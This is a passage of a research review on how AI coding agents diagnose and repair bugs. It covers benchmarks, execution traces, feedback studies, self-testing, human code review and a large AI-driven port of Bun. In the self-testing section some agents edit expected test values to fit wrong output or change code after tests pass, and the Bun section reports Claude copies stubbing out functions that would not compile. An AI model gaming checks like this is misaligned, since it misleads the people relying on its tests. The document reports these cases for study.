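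The most likely explanation is that at least 6% of runs passed both tests even though the judge decided that the agent had missed the feature, the behavior or the cause. The judge may have been wrong about these runs. Some agents may also have fixed the bug without noticing it, for instance by completing code that looked unfinished.

In another experiment, five agents received a description of the bug instead of the open-ended request. Their pass rates, which had ranged from 35.0% to 51.5%, rose to about 96%. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents can fix these bugs reliably once someone has reported them. But the Focalboard description includes an instruction to put a shared board into the new member's default sidebar category, which nearly gives the cause. A real user would more likely write "my colleague can't see the board I shared". If the other descriptions are similar, the experiment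 made the bugs easier to diagnose as well as to discover.

The agents rarely used the browser unless the instructions told them to. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened it on 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. Pass rates also fell, from 43.5% to 31.5% for GLM 5.3 and from 42.0% to 39.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The scores cover only one known bug per application, so an agent that found and fixed a different real bug got no credit.

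### Can a patch pass without a correct diagnosis?

The five benchmarks use different definitions of the root cause, so their scores can't be compared directly.

| Benchmark | What it treats as the root cause | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| RepoDebug | The lines where researchers planted a mistake | Matching line numbers, with a separate score for the repair |
| DistDebug-Bench | The smallest blocks of code that annotators consider responsible | Naming those blocks |
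| Inquest | Any file or function that the developers' fix changed, apart from tests | Ranking one of them highly |
| SWEeper-Bench | A description based on the developers' fix | Passing browser tests, with a model judging the diagnosis |
| DDBench | No labeled cause | Passing a hidden test |

Of the benchmarks that label a cause, Inquest defines it most loosely. Developers often tidy up other code while fixing a bug, so an agent can get credit for a file that had nothing to do with the failure. DistDebug-Bench excludes such changes but can reject a sensible alternative. DDBench accepts any repair that passes. This is fairer to unusual solutions, but it doesn't test whether the agent understood the problem.

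A patch can pass a test without fixing the whole problem. In the Kvrocks case, the developers' fix added a time limit for sending updates and disconnected servers that were too slow. The agents' passing patches did neither, and they stayed under the test's 512 MB limit by only about 6%, so a slightly stricter test might have rejected them.

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common such gaps are. In samples of 50 patches from each of two agents, 43 and 45 behaved like the developers' own fix. The other 12 were related to the reported problem but did not behave like the developers' fix.

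The same study found that a diagnosis can help even when it doesn't locate the cause. The agents received a chain of possible causes leading to the failure. For one agent, AutoCodeRover running Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of patches that solved the problem rose from 61% to 78% with these chains. Yet about half of the chains the researchers inspected contained no cause near the fault. The chains may have helped by explaining how the program behaves, so better repairs don't prove a diagnosis was correct.

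A patch that treats only the symptom fails if the tests check the code where the problem starts. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 software problems that needed only a small fix but that none of the tested agents had solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in 10 of the 12 cases they patched the symptom or misjudged how much the fix should cover.

One of these problems was in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On some Macs, saving a figure and loading it again doubled its resolution setting. The agent corrected the scaling in four files that display figures, while the developers changed three lines in the code that saves them. The agent's patch failed the tests. Because the study includes only problems that every agent had failed, it can't show how often a similar patch passes the tests for other problems.

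A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a successful repair either. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined false statements that agents made while working, most often about how the existing code behaved or what their changes would do. When the researchers corrected an important false statement, the agent fixed the related defect 89.0% of the time, but only 11.5% of the corrections led to a complete solution, because the patch often had other defects.

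Jiang and colleagues tested the link between diagnosis and repair more directly, but on only six bugs. An agent edited the labeled code in 9 of 18 attempts when given a diagnosis that had scored well, 2 of 18 without a diagnosis, and none of 18 with a poor one. The good diagnoses told the agent where to look, so some increase was almost certain. The researchers didn't run tests on the patches, so the results don't show how many fixed the bug.

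## Why does the gap arise, and what narrows it?

Most explanations for the gap suggest a remedy, so researchers can test an explanation by trying the remedy. For example, if models debug badly because they have rarely seen programs run, training them on records of running programs should make them better at debugging.

These tests need careful comparisons, because a remedy can work for a reason other than the one being tested. Training a model on repairs that come with extra information also gives it practice at repair, and the practice alone may explain an improvement. Similarly, a model that tries again after seeing an error message may succeed only because it had a second attempt.

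### Too little experience of running programs

Models learn mostly from the text of programs, which doesn't show what happens when the code runs. An execution trace records which lines ran and what values the variables took. Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*, wrote traces into the code as comments. In roughly their style, the original warmest-day function looks like this for the freezing week:

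```
def warmest_day(temps, names):    # (0) temps=[-4, -1, -6]
    best = 0                      # (1) best=0
    day = None                    # (2) day=None
    for i in range(len(temps)):   # (3) i=0; (4) i=1; (5) i=2
        if temps[i] > best:
            best = temps[i]
            day = i
    return names[day]             # (6) TypeError
```

The numbers give the order of events. The two lines inside the condition have no comments because they never ran, which strongly suggests that `best` started too high.

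Ni and colleagues trained PaLM 2-L, a Google model, on faulty Python programs with traces. For each program that was hard for the model, it wrote 32 explanations, each paired with a fix. The researchers kept the pairs whose fix passed every test, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for ten rounds. On 1,468 programs written for other problems, the share that the model fixed on its first attempt rose from 23.2% to 49.3%.

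They also ran the same training without traces. The table shows the percentage of programs fixed.

| Training | Tested with traces | Tested without traces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 19.0 |
| Repairs with traces | 49.3 | 40.8 |
| Repairs without traces | – | 44.1 |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on traces. Training on repair without traces raised the fix rate by 25 points, from 19.0% to 44.1%, and including traces in both training and testing added about 5 more. When both models were tested without traces, the one trained with them did slightly worse than the one trained without them. If training with traces had taught PaLM 2-L to work out how a program runs without seeing a trace, it should have kept an advantage, although the prompts in this test were also of an unfamiliar kind.

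Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, found even less benefit from traces. They trained three small open models on repairs with five kinds of traces and on the same repairs without traces. Without traces, the models fixed 39.2%, 29.1% and 24.9% of 378 faulty programs. With traces as comments in the *NExT* style, they fixed 37.6%, 29.1% and 26.2%. The best kind of trace for repair raised the share fixed by at most 1.4 points, or about five programs. Models trained only on writing code fixed 25.4%, 24.9% and 19.8%, so training on repairs helped all three.

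The largest experiment is in *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025). The team's Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and learned from traces of more than 120 million Python functions. To find out what the traces contributed, the team trained 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. The table shows the percentage of CRUXEval outputs each of these models predicted correctly and the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved.

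| Training data | Outputs predicted | Real software tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, plus recorded agent runs | 74.5 | 22.1 |

Traces made the model much better at predicting what code does but no better at fixing real software. The last row adds three million recorded runs in which an agent explored a project and tried to repair it, and these raised the repair score by about 18 tasks out of 500. The small models solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and the team measured them before any reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), so a model that traces well might still be quicker to learn repair later.

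A lack of traces in training therefore explains poor execution prediction much better than it explains poor repair. Practice at repair, including training on combined bugs, has helped more consistently.

Work in 2026 has mostly extended research on predicting program execution. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate a debugger. Given a command such as "step over this call" or "run to line 40", it predicts the program's next state, and it was right more than 90% of the time for the main commands. It can also work backwards from a state to values that could have produced it, which is closer to what someone tracing a bug needs. Beck and colleagues describe using it for automated debugging as a future goal.

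Some failures may need a different remedy. *Debugging code world models* tested the Code World Model on chains of simple operations. With five operations in a row, it was always right on numbers, lists and other non-text data (ten cases of each type), but right only 25% of the time on text. A likely cause is the way models split text into tokens. The separator "-." is a single token by itself, but in "a-.-.b" the same characters are grouped differently, so that token doesn't occur. A model asked to split the text at "-." may therefore fail to find it, and more traces wouldn't change the grouping.

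### No evidence from the running program

A person debugging a program usually runs it and looks at the values it computes, while a model that only reads the code has to work them out. In this view, the model may be able to debug well enough but lacks the evidence that running the program would provide.

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, make the argument precise. A crash often happens close to the fault. When a test fails because the answer is wrong, the error message names the line of the test that compared the answers, and that line is the same wherever the fault is. Let L be the faulty line. Information theory measures how much a piece of evidence reduces uncertainty about L, in bits, and gives

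I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

An execution trace determines the program's output, which determines whether the test passes. Each step can lose information about the bug but can't add any. Identifying the faulty line among 32 equally suspicious ones takes 5 bits of information, while a pass-or-fail result provides at most 1. The information in a trace limits how much it could help a model find the bug, but the model may fail to use that information.

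*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Debugging, an early attempt to supply this evidence. The model writes a program, receives the result of running it, explains the code, and revises it. The explanation is meant to expose mismatches between what the code does and what the task requires, much as programmers find mistakes by explaining their code to a colleague.

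Before training PaLM 2-L, Ni and colleagues measured how much traces helped six models that had no special training. When the models had to reason before answering, removing the traces lowered the average fix rate by 4.8 points on one set of programs and 4.3 on another. GPT-4's fix rate fell from 62.8% to 51.3% on the first set, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better without the traces.

Traces may also help more when the model isn't given the bug's exact location. *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) tested repair systems on real Java bugs, first giving them the exact faulty location and then only the function that contained it. Systems that just read the code did much worse when given only the function, while the system with traces didn't drop as much. That system also had several repair strategies debated against each other, so the traces may not explain the whole difference.

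A debugger goes further by letting the model choose what to inspect. Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) built *debug-gym*, an environment in which agents can use Python's debugger while repairing code. Even the best model they tested solved fewer than half of a set of real software problems. They suggested that models had seen too few recorded debugging sessions during training. *InspectCoder* (2025) used one agent to investigate the running program with a debugger and another to write the repair.

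Direct access to a debugger could even do harm, and Daxerer and colleagues cite a sharp drop in repairs. A model receives a trace in full, but with a debugger it sees only the output of the commands it issues. It has to choose where to pause, which variables to print and when to stop, and each command uses up a turn and adds text to read. A model that chooses badly can run out of turns or follow a false lead when it might have fixed the bug by reading the code. By October 2026, the newer models in Daxerer and colleagues' own experiment did at least as well with a debugger as without one, but they only had to name a line in a short program, which requires much less planning than a repair.

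### Does the feedback help, or just the extra attempt?

A model that fails, sees the error and then succeeds may have learned from the error, or may have succeeded because it got another attempt. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each easy task, a 10% chance of solving each hard one, and equal numbers of both. It solves 50% of tasks on the first attempt. If it retries each failed task from scratch without using the error, its total rises to 59%. A repair method that reaches 59% on its second attempt has therefore gained nothing from its feedback.

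Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing programs with generating independent new ones, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both approaches had the same fixed budget, and the repair budget included the original programs. Repair often did only slightly better than generating new programs, and sometimes no better. It did much better when a stronger model or a person explained what was wrong. This suggests that the models could carry out a repair but were poor at working out what needed repairing.

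In November 2026, Adnan and Kuhn applied the same test to traces. They used four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024. For each size, they collected tasks it had failed after one attempt and five repairs. They then gave each task six more attempts, either as independent new programs or as a new repair loop with traces. The table shows the totals for all four sizes.

| Benchmark | Failed tasks | Solved by new programs | Solved with one trace | Solved with all traces |
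|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

On BigCodeBench, a model shown the trace of one failed test solved 29.5% of the failed tasks, compared with 22.4% when it wrote new programs instead. (The paper's abstract gives 26.7%, which doesn't match the paper's counts.) The difference of 72 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model solved fewer tasks when shown the traces of all the failed tests than when shown one, perhaps because the useful part was harder to find.

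Traces also made the models less likely to return the program unchanged, which happened in 28% of repair attempts on BigCodeBench without traces and 8% with one trace.

Traces didn't help on LiveCodeBench's contest problems, partly because some of the tests are hidden, so the model can't see a trace of the failure. But there was almost no gain on the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that programs for contest problems more often fail because the whole method is wrong. The trace then accurately records what the program did, but no single value looks wrong. They did not classify the failures to check this.

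Two placebo-controlled studies used even smaller models. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) gave models a placebo that looked like feedback but contained nothing about the error. He tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 model-task pairs in which the model had already failed the task eight times. The model then got four more attempts at the task under each of five conditions.

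| What the model received besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program and the test results it got wrong | 26 |
| Only the test results | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic advice (the placebo) | 11 |
| Only its failed program | 8 |

The test results helped. When shown the same failed program, the models solved 26 tasks with real results and 11 with the placebo. But the failed program itself seems to have done harm, since the models solved only 8 tasks with it and 26 without it. They may have stayed too close to their first idea, or the longer prompt may have distracted them. Overall, the benefit of the test results only offset this harm, and the models did as well with no feedback at all.

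The advantage over the placebo is uncertain. It reversed in a smaller sample of 60 other tasks. In follow-up experiments on tasks the models had partly solved, execution traces did no better than their own placebo.

The second study, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40 difficult tasks. The model solved 10 tasks when the prompt included information about its errors, 12 with a placebo that had the same layout, 8 with information about the wrong error, and 7 with no feedback. İşcan also tried to put the information into the model itself by training a small set of additional weights on past errors. That version solved 8 tasks, the same number as the untrained model, and a version trained on errors matched with the wrong tasks solved 10.

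These differences are much too small to rank the conditions. Each main comparison depended on at most eight tasks that one version solved and the other didn't, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It also counted a task as solved if the program passed the public tests, without checking it on hidden ones.

The results on larger models suggest that the ability to use feedback depends partly on scale. On BigCodeBench, giving the model one trace solved 9 more tasks than having it write new programs for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 24 more for the 72-billion-parameter one. New attempts also became less productive as the models grew, because a strong model that fails a task tends to write the same wrong program again. Feedback should therefore help more, compared with a fresh start, when the model is stronger, a failing test is visible and the fault is in the details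 of the program.

### Training that rewards only the result

Developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests. A model that rewrites a whole function gets the same reward as one that finds the fault and changes a single line. If rewriting is more likely to pass the tests, this training does not encourage careful diagnosis.

The best test of this explanation is to change the reward. When Zhan and colleagues also rewarded precise edits, their model made fewer unnecessary changes and passed more of the tests, so it didn't need large rewrites to pass them. This shows that a different reward can correct the habit, but not that the usual reward caused it. Models may also rewrite code because their training text contains many more complete programs than small corrections, or because users like the additions. Prompts that ask for minimal edits also reduce the habit, without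 any training.

Rewarding a model for its final answer can cause similar problems in execution prediction, because the model can reach the right output through inconsistent reasoning. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) inserted print statements into programs and rewarded a model for predicting each printed value as well as the result. On REval, a benchmark about what happens while a program runs, the model scored 82.9%, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o and 72.3% for an earlier model trained for this kind of reasoning. The model also improved at writing code.

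Training that rewards only the result can still improve diagnosis. The *NExT* training kept an explanation whenever the fix that followed it passed the tests, without checking whether the explanation was right. Yet people's average rating of the explanations for 104 repairs rose from 34.9% before training to 50.5% after, where 100% means completely correct and helpful. A correct explanation probably makes a working fix more likely, so selecting for fixes also selected for better explanations. This link should be weaker when a model can pass the tests without diagnosing the fault, for example by reproducing a memorized function.

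### Correcting a mistake without finding it

Repair has two parts, finding the mistake and correcting it, and a model may be good at only one of them. Tyen and colleagues (2023) tested this outside programming, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. They collected step-by-step solutions to problems such as sorting words and doing arithmetic, and asked models to find the first wrong step. GPT-4, the best of them, was right only about half the time. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, it could often correct the solution by continuing from that point.

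Something similar can happen in code even when a model remembers the right fix. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined failures on a benchmark whose published fixes a model may have seen in training. One bug needed a one-line change to a function that looks up a time zone's name. The model remembered the fix but changed a neighboring function instead. In 8 of 30 failures, the model repaired only part of the bug, often because it had not found every place that needed a change.

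Finding mistakes in a long record of work is also difficult. *CodeTracer* (2026) contains 4,354 recorded runs of coding agents, with the wrong steps labeled. Without special tools, Claude Sonnet 4 found about 16% of the wrong steps, and about 17% of the steps it picked out were wrong. The task is close to the one Tyen and colleagues set, but the records are much longer and the model dates from 2025.

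The explanation no longer fits the best models when they debug short programs. The models that Daxerer and colleagues tested in October 2026 found almost every planted fault without running any code. In larger software, finding the problem still seems to be the main obstacle. Agents in SWEeper-Bench rarely failed to fix a bug once they had identified its cause, though they may have done so mainly for the easier bugs.

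Finding a bug and correcting it are also less separate than the explanation implies. Identifying the faulty line requires working out what it should have done, which is often most of the correction. Telling a model where to look therefore gives it part of the answer, so a large improvement after such a hint doesn't show that the model could already do everything except find the bug.

### Missing concepts or uneven skill?

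People disagree about what to conclude about the models from these failures. Mancoridis and colleagues call it "Potemkin understanding" when a model passes the questions that would show understanding in a person but then misapplies the concept in ways that no person would. They also asked models to judge their own examples, and found that the judgments often contradicted the examples. They take this as a sign that the problem is more than a wrong belief, because a model with a consistent wrong belief would give judgments that matched its examples.

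The equivalent in debugging would be a model that correctly explains off-by-one errors, then writes one and defends the code as correct. On this view, a fluent explanation of a concept is poor evidence that a model can apply it.

Alternatively, the model may have the concept but apply it unevenly. Producing an example under several constraints takes more work than recalling a definition, and a model can get any part of it wrong. Hu and Frank's finding that harder test formats hide models' abilities, especially those of small models, supports this view.

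A reminder or more time to reason may be enough to fix an uneven skill, but a reminder shouldn't supply a missing concept. Many failures among leading models look like uneven skill. GPT-5.2 predicted most errors in crashing programs only after the instructions mentioned errors, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted about twice as many outputs of short runs with high reasoning as with minimal reasoning. Such small changes could not have taught either model what an error or a loop is.

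This doesn't fully answer Mancoridis and colleagues, who could reply that a person who understands errors wouldn't need the reminder. Part of the disagreement is about how reliably someone must use a concept before we say they have it. For a developer, it matters more whether a better prompt will fix the problem or the model needs more training.

The strongest evidence that the gap comes from missing ability is from small models. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, in *Décalage* (November 2026), compared the plans of four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with the code they then wrote. The models turned 166 sections of real requirements documents into C++ functions, writing a few steps that explained how and why they would implement each function before writing its code. Each model did this once with a general prompt and once with a prompt that asked for secure code.

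Asking for secure code changed the explanations more than the programs. The share of reasoning steps about matters such as validation and memory safety rose from 7.1% to 18.1%. The share of functions containing a recognizable check, such as a test for empty input, rose from 23% to 39%. But many functions whose explanation mentioned a check did not contain one: 66% under the general prompt and 50% under the secure prompt.

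In one case, the function had to validate a web page. The model's explanation covered parsing the page, looking for harmful content and using suitable libraries, but the function contained only comments and `return true`, so it would accept any page.

The exact percentages depend on a search for certain patterns in the code. The search could miss an unusual check or count one unrelated to the check in the explanation, and nobody compared its results with a human reading. Still, the explanations partly matched the code. Under the secure prompt, 50% of the functions whose explanation mentioned a check contained one, compared with 17% of the others.

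Mahmud and colleagues then gave the models two rounds of repair using error messages from the compiler, which turns C++ into code a computer can run. They called a section usable if it compiled and none of its functions was empty. For three of the models combined, usable sections rose from 8.4% to 17.5% under the general prompt, mostly because the models filled in missing functions. The share that compiled rose only from 16.5% to 20.5%, and it hardly changed under the secure prompt, so the messages did little to help the models correct the errors described. The fourth model, DeepCoder, gained almost nothing from the repairs.

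The model described the right checks for the web page function and wrote none of them, which looks like Potemkin understanding but may also result from the experiment's design. The models had to go straight from a requirement to code, without first designing the data that the functions would share, and many functions used data types that the models had never defined. A model might be able to write a check for a well-defined input and still leave it out when it has to invent the rest of the program at the same time. Mahmud and colleagues suggest adding a design step, but they have not tested whether it would bring the code closer to the plan.

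## How far can people rely on code that a model wrote and checked?

Passing a check makes a program more likely to be correct. How much more likely depends on three rates:

- e, the share of programs that are wrong before the check
- d, the detection rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the check rejects
- f, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct programs that it rejects

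The check can be a set of tests, a model's review or a person's review. A wrong program gets through with probability 1 − d and a correct one with probability 1 − f, so the chance that an accepted program is wrong is

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose 20% of programs are wrong (e), the check catches 71% of the wrong ones (d), and it rejects 10% of the correct ones (f). Of 1,000 programs, 200 are wrong, and the check accepts 58 of them. It also accepts 720 of the 800 correct programs, so about 7.5% of the 778 accepted programs are wrong. These inputs are illustrative, but the models in VIBEPASS recognized roughly 71% of hard faulty programs.

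On harder work, programs that pass the same check are more likely to be wrong. If half of the programs were wrong before the check, 24% of the accepted ones would be wrong, compared with 1.7% if only 5% were wrong before it. False alarms have much less effect on the error rate among accepted programs, and removing them entirely would only lower it from 7.5% to 6.8%. They mainly waste effort, since 80 of the 222 rejected programs were correct.

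### When the author and the checker make the same mistake

The formula leaves out a problem with d. Suppose a model wrote the faulty room-booking function because it mistook back-to-back bookings for a clash. Its own test for such bookings will have "clash" as the correct answer, so the function will pass every time.

If the checker makes the same mistake as the writer in a fraction s of the wrong programs and never catches those, the detection rate falls from d to (1 − s)d. With s at 30%, it falls from 71% to about 50%. The table shows the share of accepted programs that are wrong when a program must pass one, two or three checks, assuming the checks are otherwise independent.

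| Number of checks | No shared mistakes | 30% of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.8% |

Extra checks help a lot in the first column and very little in the second. A fourth check would raise the second column's figure to 10.4%, because false alarms would remove more correct programs while programs with the shared mistakes kept passing.

### Agents that tested their own engineering code

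*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studies self-checking in finite element analysis, which predicts how an object bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving equations for all of them together. A program of this kind can run smoothly and produce plausible numbers that are wrong.

A study reported in November 2026 tested 15 models on 17 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. The models first wrote programs without running them. Separately, they wrote tests, and a test counted as a success only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones chosen for it. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer, with 87.1% of its programs correct, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna got 54.1% of its programs right and 74.3% of its tests. Programs and tests were scored by different rules, so the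 difference between one model's two scores means little. However, the change in ranking shows that the best programmer isn't necessarily the best tester.

Six of the models then worked as agents that could run code, test it and revise it before submitting. In 1,020 runs, they submitted 926 programs, and 249 of those (27%) were wrong. This percentage is what the formula calculates, with each agent checking its own code. The tasks were hard and some of the models were cheap, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary code.

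Hamdi and colleagues examined how the agents had checked those 249 programs and found six kinds of failure. A program could have more than one.

| Failure in checking | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on distorted shapes |
| The checks were too general to confirm the numbers | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as symmetry, which a wrong program can also have |
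| The code and its reference calculation shared an unchecked assumption or error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material property in both the program and the expected results |
| The agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests passed and never ran them again |
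| The tests were too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would pass |

The exact percentages are uncertain because the three models that classified the failures disagreed on 145 of them, and a fourth model decided those cases. The 28.5% also covers only wrong programs that the agents submitted. Agents are more likely to catch a mistake that their tests don't share, so shared mistakes are probably less common among all the errors they made.

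### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues also tried dividing the work between two agents. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but not read its code, and only the tester could approve the submission.

In one task, which involved a rubber-like material, Claude Fable 5.1's first program matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra, acting as the tester, then tried other loads and shapes, and the program failed seven of 15 tests. Fable corrected one calculation, which reduced the failures to four. Astra then added a test that moved the whole edge of the object by the same amount, which should move every point inside it equally. One point moved differently, and Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark's own.

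The overall gain depended on which model wrote the code and which tested it. Without a tester and without running any code, Astra got 70 of 85 programs right. With Fable as its tester, it got 79. Fable improved only from 74 to 75 with Astra as its tester. Some of Astra's gain could come from running code rather than from having a separate tester. Hamdi and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't test either model as a single agent that could run code.

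### Do people understand the code a model writes for them?

A person reviewing the code might catch what the model misses, but only if they understand it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested such understanding in November with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. They didn't know their understanding would be tested afterwards.

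The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's own two methods and five in a prepared solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

| | Written alone | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writing time | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
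| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Using the chatbot saved ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching, but participants missed 28 of 140 faults in the code from the chatbot sessions, compared with 16 of 140 in the code they had written alone. They spent less time per fault on self-written code, though the difference is only just statistically significant (95% interval from about 1% to 38% less time).

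Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in self-written code and 34% of those they found in chatbot code. Remembering the code helps right after someone writes a method, but would probably help less months later. In an exploratory analysis, people who used more of the chatbot's lines unchanged took longer to find faults.

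Before the search, 33 participants rated how well they understood each solution, from 1 to 5. Twelve rated the self-written code higher, three rated the chatbot code higher, and 18 rated the two equally. Higher ratings went with faster searching, so the participants had some sense of how well they understood the code.

Everyone in the 33 interviews agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Nine said it feels more like a stranger's code. Five thought that making mistakes while writing code had taught them where to look for faults. Ten admitted to checking generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." To compensate, some spend more time reading the code and others ask for smaller pieces. Eleven were more comfortable giving a model work that is simple, easy to verify or not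 critical.

The methods were very short, and the chatbot was Qwen3-32B, a small model that the researchers ran without its reasoning mode. A stronger model might write clearer code or give people even less reason to read it.

### AI help and debugging skill

Using AI while learning may also weaken the skill needed to review code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either.

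Shen and Tamkin attribute the better scores to running into errors and fixing them. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it for explanations or concepts averaged 65 to 86%, depending on the pattern of use, while those who relied on it to write or debug the code averaged 24 to 39%. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that these groups are small and that the study didn't formally test the differences between them. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn.

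People can produce a working program with a model's help and still understand it poorly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The agent's users produced more accurate programs but did much worse on questions about their own code. Among them, students with stronger backgrounds understood their programs better but didn't write better ones, so a teacher or manager couldn't have told them from the rest by looking only at the programs.

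### More code for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the software. The average rose from 21.2 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper links an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened at the same time for all developers and may have other causes.

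The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. If the average grew by the same proportion, each reviewer had more than three times as many lines to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
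| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |

Code quality didn't visibly collapse, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But that measure only captures faults that someone noticed and undid, so it misses many defects, outages and growing maintenance problems. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, faster than pull requests overall, and the records don't show whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Reassuringly, developers didn't open bug fixes more often than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

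The company moved much of its checking from people to models just as models began to write most of its code. If the models that write the code and the models that check it make the same mistakes, the rise in automatic review to 84% adds less protection than it appears to.

This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, and review may have changed less elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey from November, 89% of developers said they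 check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

### A million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript software, shows how far people can rely on code that nobody has read in full. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and that the project added about a million lines in 11 days. He puts the cost at around $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

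The most important safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which contains about 60,000 tests that make more than a million individual checks. The suite is in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. Because the tests were written before the port began, the copies of Claude writing the new code couldn't build their own misunderstandings into the expected results. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on all platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed by hand that they were running.

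Each change also went to at least two other copies of Claude, which saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to another library, which would release it a moment later. But Rust released the memory immediately, so the library would have used invalid memory and then released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

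Sumner could also judge the process because he had written the first version of Bun himself. He tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448, and compared much of the Zig and Rust code side by side. When copies of Claude began substituting empty functions for ones that wouldn't compile, he changed the reviewers' instructions instead of correcting each case.

Even so, 19 known faults got through, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one, an important step was inside a check that Zig always runs. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version it builds for users, so the step was left out too. The developers' version worked, so only a test of the users' version could have exposed the fault.

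After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also began feeding automatically generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. These tests have run 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes.

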